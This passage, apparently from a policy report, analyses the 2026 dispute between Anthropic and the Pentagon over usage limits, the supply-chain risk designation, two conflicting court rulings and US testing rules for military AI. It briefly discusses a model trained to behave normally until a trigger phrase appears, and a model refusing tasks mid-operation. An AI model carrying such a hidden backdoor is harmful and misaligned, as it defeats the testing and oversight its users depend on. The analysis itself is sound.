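Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but nobody outside Anthropic elected its chief executive, Amodei, or can dismiss him. Hegseth made this point on 27 February when he wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions, but he and Hegseth disagree over whether ruling out a whole category of use in advance is one.

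The argument gets stronger as the number of suppliers grows. If each of the eight companies set its own list of forbidden uses, a planner whose system combined three of their models would have to follow three lists, none of which a legislature had voted on. The companies could also change their lists as their owners or opinions changed.

Broad limits are also hard to apply. The official who spoke to Axios said that there was considerable grey area around both of Anthropic's exceptions and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. Some naval missile defences, for example, fire without a person choosing each target. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten, which mostly sides with Anthropic, describes some of these weapons as clearly appropriate. A legal adviser on a ship would have to work out whether "lethal autonomous warfare" covers a defence system that might also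 shoot down a crewed aircraft.

Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception in such cases. He had earlier described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, if Michael's account of the meeting is right, the procedure would be poorly suited to a missile attack, where the military may have only minutes to respond.

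Michael's larger fear is a refusal in the middle of a fight. The military is trying to give swarms of drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy, partly to keep up with China, and Michael said he needed a partner who would not "wig out in the middle", as SecurityWeek reported. People could die because of a delay of a few minutes, and the supplier would not have to explain the delay to their families.

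The likelihood of a refusal depends on its source. Contract law discourages the company from deliberately stopping work. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that standard Pentagon contracts require a supplier to keep working diligently while a dispute is unresolved and to comply with the contracting officer's decision. Stopping work would probably be a serious breach. If OpenAI's agreement had such a clause, it would also weaken the company's assurance that it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms, because the government could dispute the breach and demand service in the meantime.

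A model's training can cause it to decline a prompt, and no contract clause can prevent that. The sources conflict on whether this was a real prospect with Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced its two limits both in the contract and through safeguards built into its models, but the California court describes the limits on Pentagon use as purely contractual. Testers can try realistic requests before deployment, which would catch many refusals but might miss unusual ones.

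### The developer's case

Amodei's main argument on weapons was that a developer has seen its model fail in ways that a customer may not have seen yet. He wrote that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them in principle, but he considered today's models too unreliable to select and attack targets alone. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

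This expertise does not extend to the Pentagon's own tasks, which Anthropic cannot see. The developer's warning is good evidence for whoever makes the decision, but it does not show that the developer should decide.

The argument about surveillance law is stronger. A guest post on Astral Codex Ten points out that the cost of surveillance used to protect people where the law did not. An agency could buy a month of everyone's messages, but nobody could read them all. A language model can read them all, and it could score each citizen for presumed loyalty. Legislators wrote the present rules when such analysis was impractical. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government therefore gains practical power with every better model, without any vote on whether it should.

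Sellers may also decline work they think is unsafe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* defends the company mainly on this ground, arguing that the limits were in the original contract and that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon may likewise reject a supplier that insists on limits, as Amodei acknowledged when he offered to help the military move to another provider.

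Google has used this freedom more quietly. After thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, its early work on recognising objects in drone footage, the company did not seek follow-on contracts, as Trope recounts. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. A company can decline to sell a drone swarm, but a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, and the seller can rule out that one only by writing a limit into the contract or refusing the whole sale.

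The effect of a refusal also depends on how many alternatives the military has. In February, the official who spoke to Axios admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Anthropic's refusal could have left the military with a worse tool. With eight suppliers on classified networks, one company's limits constrain the Pentagon much less, so it has less reason to compel any of them.

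Neither side has a convincing claim to decide alone. Elected officials have a stronger claim to set rules for war, but voters can hold them to those rules only if someone outside the Pentagon can read the rules, and Warren could not. Anthropic stated its two limits openly, but the public cannot change them. Rosen concludes that contracts are no substitute for public rules, which seems right for both the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements.

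### Which limits could better evidence lift?

Good test results could answer objections about how well a model works, but not objections about what a government should be able to do to people. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a model that makes no mistakes and see which objections remain.

If a model could distinguish soldiers from civilians more reliably than trained troops do, even when an enemy was trying to deceive it, Amodei's main reason for the limit on fully autonomous weapons would be gone. He also wrote that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. The Pentagon could supply those through rules and command arrangements rather than a better model.

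But one objection would become more serious. Astral Codex Ten's guest authors argue that soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, such as orders to fire on protesters, and that rulers behave better because they know this. A flawless and obedient machine would remove that check. Amodei may have this concern partly in mind when he mentions the "critical judgment" of professional troops, although he presents it as a question of what weapons can be relied on to do.

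Nearly the opposite is true of mass surveillance, where the limit rests mostly on values and progress in AI strengthens the case for it. Reliability is also a concern, since Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A perfect model would fix that, but it would also compile a more complete picture of each person's life, which Amodei calls incompatible with democratic values.

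New legislation might resolve part of the surveillance dispute, though new evidence could not. Amodei's complaint is partly that the law has fallen behind. If Congress required a warrant before agencies could buy Americans' records, an "any lawful use" clause would exclude warrantless purchases. If Congress debated such purchases and expressly allowed them, Anthropic could still refuse on principle, but it could no longer argue that the law had fallen behind.

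OpenAI's third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, also rests on both kinds of reason. A perfect model would not give anyone the wrong score, but many people would still object to the government scoring citizens. The published contract does not make clear which reason applies, because it covers only decisions for which existing authorities require human approval.

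The distinction therefore works better for the reasons behind a limit than for the limit as a whole. A contract could divide each limit accordingly. The part about reliability could lapse once the model passed a test both parties had agreed on, while the part about values stayed in place until legislators acted or one party withdrew. To do this in the 2026 talks, the parties would have had to agree on who ran the test and how many errors were too many.

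In a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, quoted by Freedom Bunker (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms also bar "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His claim does not match the court's account, in which Anthropic had insisted on only two exceptions, or Amodei's statement that the military used Claude for operational planning.

Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different documents. Anthropic had "agreed to eliminate most restrictions", so older versions of the Pentagon terms must have contained others. The commercial terms were stricter still. Michael complained that companies supplying the Pentagon could not use the software for what they needed, so he may have been describing the terms that apply to those companies. But he has also changed his explanation before. Gizmodo reported that in March he told CNBC the trouble was a "policy preference"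 built into the model. Publishing the terms that applied on 27 February, along with each side's last drafts, would settle most of the dispute.

If the two extra limits do exist, a company might lift a ban on battlefield management given evidence that its model can judge a fast-moving fight well, since the obvious worry is that it would misjudge one. A ban on weapons development seems to be more about values. A company that objects to designing weapons is unlikely to change its mind just because its model has become better at designing them.

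### Slow progress in Congress

In April 2026 Axios described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI. Advocacy groups hoped to add some to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Future of Life Institute wanted more openness about AI companies' dealings with the Pentagon and more modern testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a "five-second rule", which would guarantee the person controlling an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think before it acts. The rule would be easy to check, but an analyst with 72 seconds for each recommendation would satisfy it without necessarily having read the reports behind any of them.

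A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust guardrails in the same bill.

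By mid-November the two chambers had not agreed on a final text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. The hardest disputes concern total defence spending and Iran, so the AI provisions could be dropped for reasons that have little to do with AI. Warren has also asked Hegseth whether he plans to change Directive 3000.09, which he can do without a vote in Congress. Democrats have promised close oversight of Pentagon contracting when they take over, which could make the suppliers' terms public before any new limits become law.

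## Can a government exclude a supplier because it does not trust it?

The Pentagon may buy AI models from whichever company it likes, and Anthropic never disputed this. A supply-chain risk designation also keeps the supplier's technology out of products that other companies sell to the Pentagon, and it officially labels the supplier a danger to national security. Congress attached conditions to this power. In 2026 two federal courts considered whether the Pentagon had met them when it designated Anthropic, and they reached opposite results within a month.

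### Two statutes with different definitions of risk

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate statutes. Congress wrote the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that the global trade in information technology had left military networks open to attack. A typical case would be a foreign intelligence service paying a factory to hide a circuit in a router. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

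The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may do such things, so the supplier does not have to be an enemy. It also uses "manipulate" where the older statute uses "subvert".

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | Any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
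| Acts that count | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, taking data, other manipulation |
| Who must recommend it | Senior purchasing and technology officials, relying on a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary | The agency's chief acquisition and information officers |
| Required written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, plus which purchases the exclusion covers |
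| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to reply, which the agency may postpone in an urgent case |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits for the reason given in the last row. Hickey (2026) writes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier that an agency excludes under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the Washington court. Anthropic filed there and in California on 9 March.

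### The four-page memo

Hegseth announced the designation on Friday, 27 February. The written reasons followed on Monday in the four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael later explained that his own office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025.

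Michael's technical fears were interference during an operation, "drift" (a decline in performance as new data came in), backdoors and hidden biases. He also complained that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", become "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned a military use of its model. He argued that the contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

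He also described how the risk had grown from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat. Every step he described was something Anthropic said or asked for. Claude was the same software in March as it had been when the Pentagon was content with it.

The government later gave up much of this. Its lawyers stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The claim about drift has the same weakness, because a delivered model does not change. The "approval role" turned out to be a disputed procedure for requesting exceptions to the usage policy. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as he had on 27 February.

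The only remaining grounds were the fear that Anthropic might plant a flaw in a future version of Claude and the argument that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company not to do so.

### California: open disagreement is not sabotage

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Openly refusing certain contract terms is different, and Lin found that the government had not explained why it should lead to secret sabotage. She reasoned that if stubbornness or awkward questions made a supplier an "adversary", the statute would no longer limit the secretary.

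Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had stated that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The statute required him to discuss such measures in his notices to Congress, but his six identical letters did not. The risk assessment came from the wrong official. Lin rejected the government's claim that these errors were harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

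Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. Lin held that this violated the company's right to due process. She thought an earlier hearing could have made a difference because Anthropic could have corrected the misunderstanding of Claude behind the Pentagon's main fear. She relied on a decision the Washington appeals court had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Under that decision, the government must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before acting against it, unless there is a specific need for urgency.

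Her most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The company had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. This was fairly easy because Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had listed the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for distrust in his memo. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures against a company that had refused the terms without criticising it publicly.

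The government argued that Anthropic's refusal to sign created the risk. Lin's best answer was the timing. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon gave the company security clearances and praise, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. She also inferred that signing would not have spared the company the designation, because the government held that Anthropic might tamper with a model whatever its contract said. This point is weaker, since a buyer can reasonably be more suspicious of a supplier that signed under pressure than of one that agreed from the start.

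The government's later behaviour also weakened its case. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports cited in the ruling said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. It is hard to believe that officials would install the model at an intelligence agency if they expected Anthropic to poison it, although an agency might accept some risk to get an unusually good cybersecurity tool.

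Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### Washington: the secretary may judge the risk

The Washington court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the court agreed to hear the case quickly.

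Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing on 19 May, judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth and stressed how unpredictable a "black box" model is. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no "evidence of maliciousness". She called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

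The judges split the same way on 25 September, when they upheld the designation two to one (192 F.4th 537). Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. The court also accepted that the Pentagon could act at once on urgent national security grounds (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

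According to the National Law Review's account, the majority also treated the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as a way of manipulating the product. This reading depends on the phrase "or otherwise manipulate" in § 4713, which follows a list of sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. The phrase could cover only acts as hostile as the others on the list, or it could cover any deliberate shaping of how a product behaves, whatever the motive. Under the broader reading, all the companies that replaced Anthropic also manipulate their products, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The secretary could then choose which of them to designate.

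Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. That argument would support the majority and contradicts what she said in May, so the summary is almost certainly missing the word "not".

### What each court accepted as evidence of distrust

The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary, while the Washington judges only had to decide whether any person might manipulate Claude. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, since Lin found retaliation and a denial of due process and the Washington majority found no violation. But Lin was also considering the president's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's boycott, both of which went well beyond excluding a supplier from Pentagon purchases.

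Lin looked for a motive to commit sabotage and found none. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage". This is the best argument for the designation, because an army that depends on one company's goodwill has a problem even if the company is honest. But the argument applies to every sole supplier, including the maker of a jet engine, and armies usually deal with that risk by finding a second source.

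Lin gave little weight to Anthropic's past refusals because the company had made them openly and had never tried to stop an operation. They mattered more to the appeals court in Washington because a developer can train a model to refuse tasks the developer objects to. The court also gave weight to Anthropic's ability to offer new versions, which Lin had discounted because the Pentagon decides whether to install them.

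The opacity of AI models is the weakest ground for singling out one company. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Opacity makes trust more important, because a buyer who cannot inspect a product has to rely more on its maker, but it does not show which makers deserve that trust.

### Could testing have settled it?

Testing could have dealt with some of Michael's fears. If Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to plan a strike, testers would probably have discovered this by asking for a strike plan. Hidden bias is harder to find, although testers can compare a model's answers with those of people and other models, as the Pentagon already did.

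A deliberately planted flaw is the hardest kind to find by testing. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it met a particular phrase, and no tester would think to try that phrase. No set of tests could have ruled this out for Claude or for the models of the eight suppliers that the Pentagon accepted in May. This gap in testing therefore justifies excluding one company only if there is some reason to think that company is more likely than the others to exploit it.

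The result therefore depended largely on who had to supply that reason. Lin expected it from the government, which had not claimed that its audit of existing Anthropic software had found anything malicious. The Washington majority left the judgement to the secretary. Courts usually defer to officials' predictions about national security, and judges are poorly placed to estimate the odds of sabotage. But deference is easier to justify when the officials have done the analysis. Here, officials wrote the analysis after Hegseth had announced its conclusion, and its main technical claim was wrong.

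Both statutes allow exclusion only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the Pentagon had some fairly obvious alternatives. It could have kept the version of Claude it had already tested and declined new ones, or used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude with the help Anthropic had offered.

The government replied that its ordinary powers would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Lin noted that the memo had never raised this concern and pointed to a rule that generally bars contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has debarred. Lin's answer is incomplete because the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor might argue that Claude is one. Still, the government could have used the memo to explain this gap. The Washington majority implicitly accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure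 would be enough when it held that he had stayed within every limit of the 2018 act.

### What contractors have to do

The Pentagon's chief information officer told the department on 5 March that the prohibition on Anthropic's products applied to all its contracts with the defence industry, and that officials should write it into current and future ones. Contractors then had to find out where they were using Claude, which is simple for a company that sells a chatbot built on the model but much harder for one whose programmers used Claude to write parts of a logistics system two years earlier.

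Trade associations told the California court that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" on products containing work done with Anthropic's help. Industry Trade Associations (2026) also filed a brief on these burdens in Washington. According to Anthropic's executives, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic is a party to the case, but the government did not rebut its figures. The government pointed to Anthropic's growth in the spring, which came after Lin suspended the measures in March.

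By April, under the two courts' early orders, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, MeriTalk reported. The final rulings appear to keep that distinction, since Lin rejected Hegseth's wider boycott and the Washington court upheld the designation under § 4713. A shipbuilder could let its marketing staff use Claude, for example, but could not put the model into a maintenance system for the Navy. The status of the logistics code is still unclear, and its owner would have to check the wording of each contract.

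The law on this could change again. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though the other judges could take up the argument in Henderson's dissent. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Even if the full court takes the case, contractors will still have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work unless the judges suspend or overturn the designation.

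## What do the rules require to be tested before deployment, and of whom?

Judge Lin relied partly on the Pentagon's own testing of each new Claude model, but the department's most detailed published rules on testing AI apply to weapons. A tool that ranks targets for an analyst falls under looser rules, and President Trump rescinded the most specific of those in June 2026. The American rules also assign duties to the military, so they apply to the developer mainly through contracts.

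### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group but a model of tank does not, so a missile launched to find and destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous.

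Both kinds of weapon must go through verification, validation and two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an opponent who adapts to it and that it keeps to the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot keep to those limits must break off the attack or ask the operator. Testers must also look for unintended behaviour. If a weapon contains AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Changes made after the first operational test must be tested to show that they have not weakened critical safety features.

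The directive requires "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements but sets no numerical thresholds, so someone in each programme has to choose them. It states that "acceptable" does not mean getting the risk as low as possible by never firing.

The armed service that acquires a weapon tests it. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for operational testing and approves the test plans of major programmes. Congress created the director's office in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people buying them. The chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing the AI. All of them are part of the Pentagon, and the directive gives no duties to a developer or integrator.

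An autonomous weapon also needs two senior reviews. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check the test results, the operators' training, the monitoring arrangements and the final legal review. If the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so development needs his approval.

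Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews but must still pass the tests. These include semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles, supervised systems that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) counts among the directive's significant loopholes. The waiver covers only the two reviews, so the testing requirements still apply. It may also have mattered little at first, because in 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. This was either because nobody was building such weapons or because the exemptions covered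 the ones being built.

The 2023 revision left the directive's undefined standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" unchanged, as Scharre (2023) pointed out in a line-by-line commentary. The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the revision, explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

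### When does targeting software count as a weapon?

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or "systems that are not weapon systems". The ranking tool in the invented example cannot fire anything, so it seems to be exempt. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to point out potential targets to operators or prioritize selected targets. The same software would therefore have to meet the directive's testing requirements if the army built it into a rocket launcher, but probably not if it ran as a separate program on a classified network, even if the army used its list to fire the same rockets at the same warehouse.

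CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the "AI-enabled kill chain" (the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike) as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also sees a critical gap, because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

The CSIS proposal is convincing for software whose output goes almost directly to a weapon, but less so where analysts use a list only to decide what to read first. Asking three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve each such tool, and again after each major change, would slow useful software for little benefit. Extending only the testing requirements to decision-support systems used in targeting would avoid most of that delay.

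The military's plans make the distinction less stable. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine, which describes how US forces decide what to fire at. The new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present. But under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that selects and attacks targets while a person watches is autonomous, even if that person can stop it. Moving to that arrangement would therefore require the senior reviews, unless an exemption applied or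 somebody changed the directive first.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, required Hegseth to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No public report of a new version had appeared by late November, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

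### The 2024 framework and its replacement

For a short time, a separate US framework covered software, including decision-support systems, as well as weapons. In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security, later known as NSM-25, that required this framework for governing AI and managing its risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI*. The framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, for example, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test in realistic conditions and keep monitoring the system afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices in writing for a particular use.

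The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. Trump's memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but that phrase presumably covers a document that NSM-25 ordered. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The memorandum says earlier administrations imposed undue bureaucracy and made it hard for troops to get the most advanced technology.

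NSPM-11 applies to every AI system that the military and intelligence agencies adopt, including decision-support systems. It requires these systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing, but it does not describe any tests. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little information on how to protect rights in practice. That is true of the memorandum itself, but the practical instructions are supposed to come later. A governance policy and a classified annex were due by 3 September. By 3 October, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI to White House officials, who review them before any publication, so good methods may already exist that the public cannot see.

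The memorandum is more specific about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects contracts to include such terms. A sealed copy such as Claude Gov already satisfies the condition. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with it because OpenAI updates its own filters, and changing a filter that blocks requests could well count as a material modification.

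Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, as far as the law allows. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, for instance to keep testing a product, but its head must report the exception to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum describes this exception process in detail but gives no procedure for deciding whether a model has passed its tests.

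### Guidance for every kind of military AI

A 2021 memo also set out six "responsible AI" tenets for all Pentagon projects. They stress oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on the tenets on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 projects that use AI. The ten included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions.

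Most of the officials had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Ten projects are too few to estimate how the other 300 are doing, and some of the ten were at an early stage, when a monitoring plan may reasonably be missing. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day" and not a department instruction, so a project that ignores them breaks no rule. The division that teaches staff about them was authorised to hire ten people in 2023, but only three were in post in February 2026.

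Congress has started to write firmer requirements. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to set up a team from several offices to assess AI models, and to produce a common framework for those assessments by mid-2027. The assessments would cover a general-purpose language model itself, even if it is not connected to a weapon. Until then, a large decision-support programme may face operational testing under the Pentagon's ordinary acquisition rules, which include a 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems. The manual applies to programmes that the operational test office oversees, so it may not cover a small tool that a unit builds for itself.

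The Pentagon has precise rules for code that language models write, but no published rule is as specific about a model's recommendation to strike a target. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a department-wide instruction has treated AI-generated code as "unverified input" since 8 September 2026. Developers must review this code as carefully as code written by people, and a person must approve any change to a safety-critical function. The team must also record which models and versions it used. AI services approved for proprietary software must guarantee in their contracts that they will not train public models on government data, and they must let officials audit their use.

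### The pressure for speed

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 requires the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes the ability to meet that deadline a main criterion for buying a model. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. On its face, these could include the testing required by Directive 3000.09, because the directive is Pentagon policy. The directive's own waiver covers only the senior reviews.

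Hegseth justifies the thirty-day deadline by arguing that moving too slowly against rivals is a greater risk than fielding imperfect AI. He is partly right, because an analyst who has to use last year's model may miss launchers that a better one would have found, and an opponent may already have the better one. But thirty days is short for testers who have to start again with each version, and the deadline runs from the public release, before anyone has installed the model on a classified network. The case for haste is also weaker for a military that already has a working model than for a unit with no tool at all, because the military loses only the improvement while it waits.

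The staff for independent checks has also shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the operational test office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run most tests themselves, so testing continues, but fewer people outside the services are left to read a test plan and notice, for example, that all the sample reports come from open desert.

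The case for speed is much better for some weapons, such as defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on these defences that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, which makes sense for a base that drones attack every night. When testing points to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. One armed service may not repeat a safety review that another has done for the same system and use, unless a material change has created new risk.

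Sharing results saves time with few drawbacks if the second user's conditions are the same as the first's, but this is hard to establish with AI. A jammer tested against one kind of drone in a desert may mistake an ambulance radio for a control signal in a city, and someone has to decide whether the city counts as a new use. The memo also exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review.

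Who runs the tests may change. On 30 September Hegseth began work on a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate committee's defence bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Only the Senate version includes this provision. Troops who will use a weapon often know best what a realistic test looks like, but they would be testing equipment their own command wanted to field. Congress created the independent test office because of that conflict of interest.

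### Britain, Japan, India and NATO

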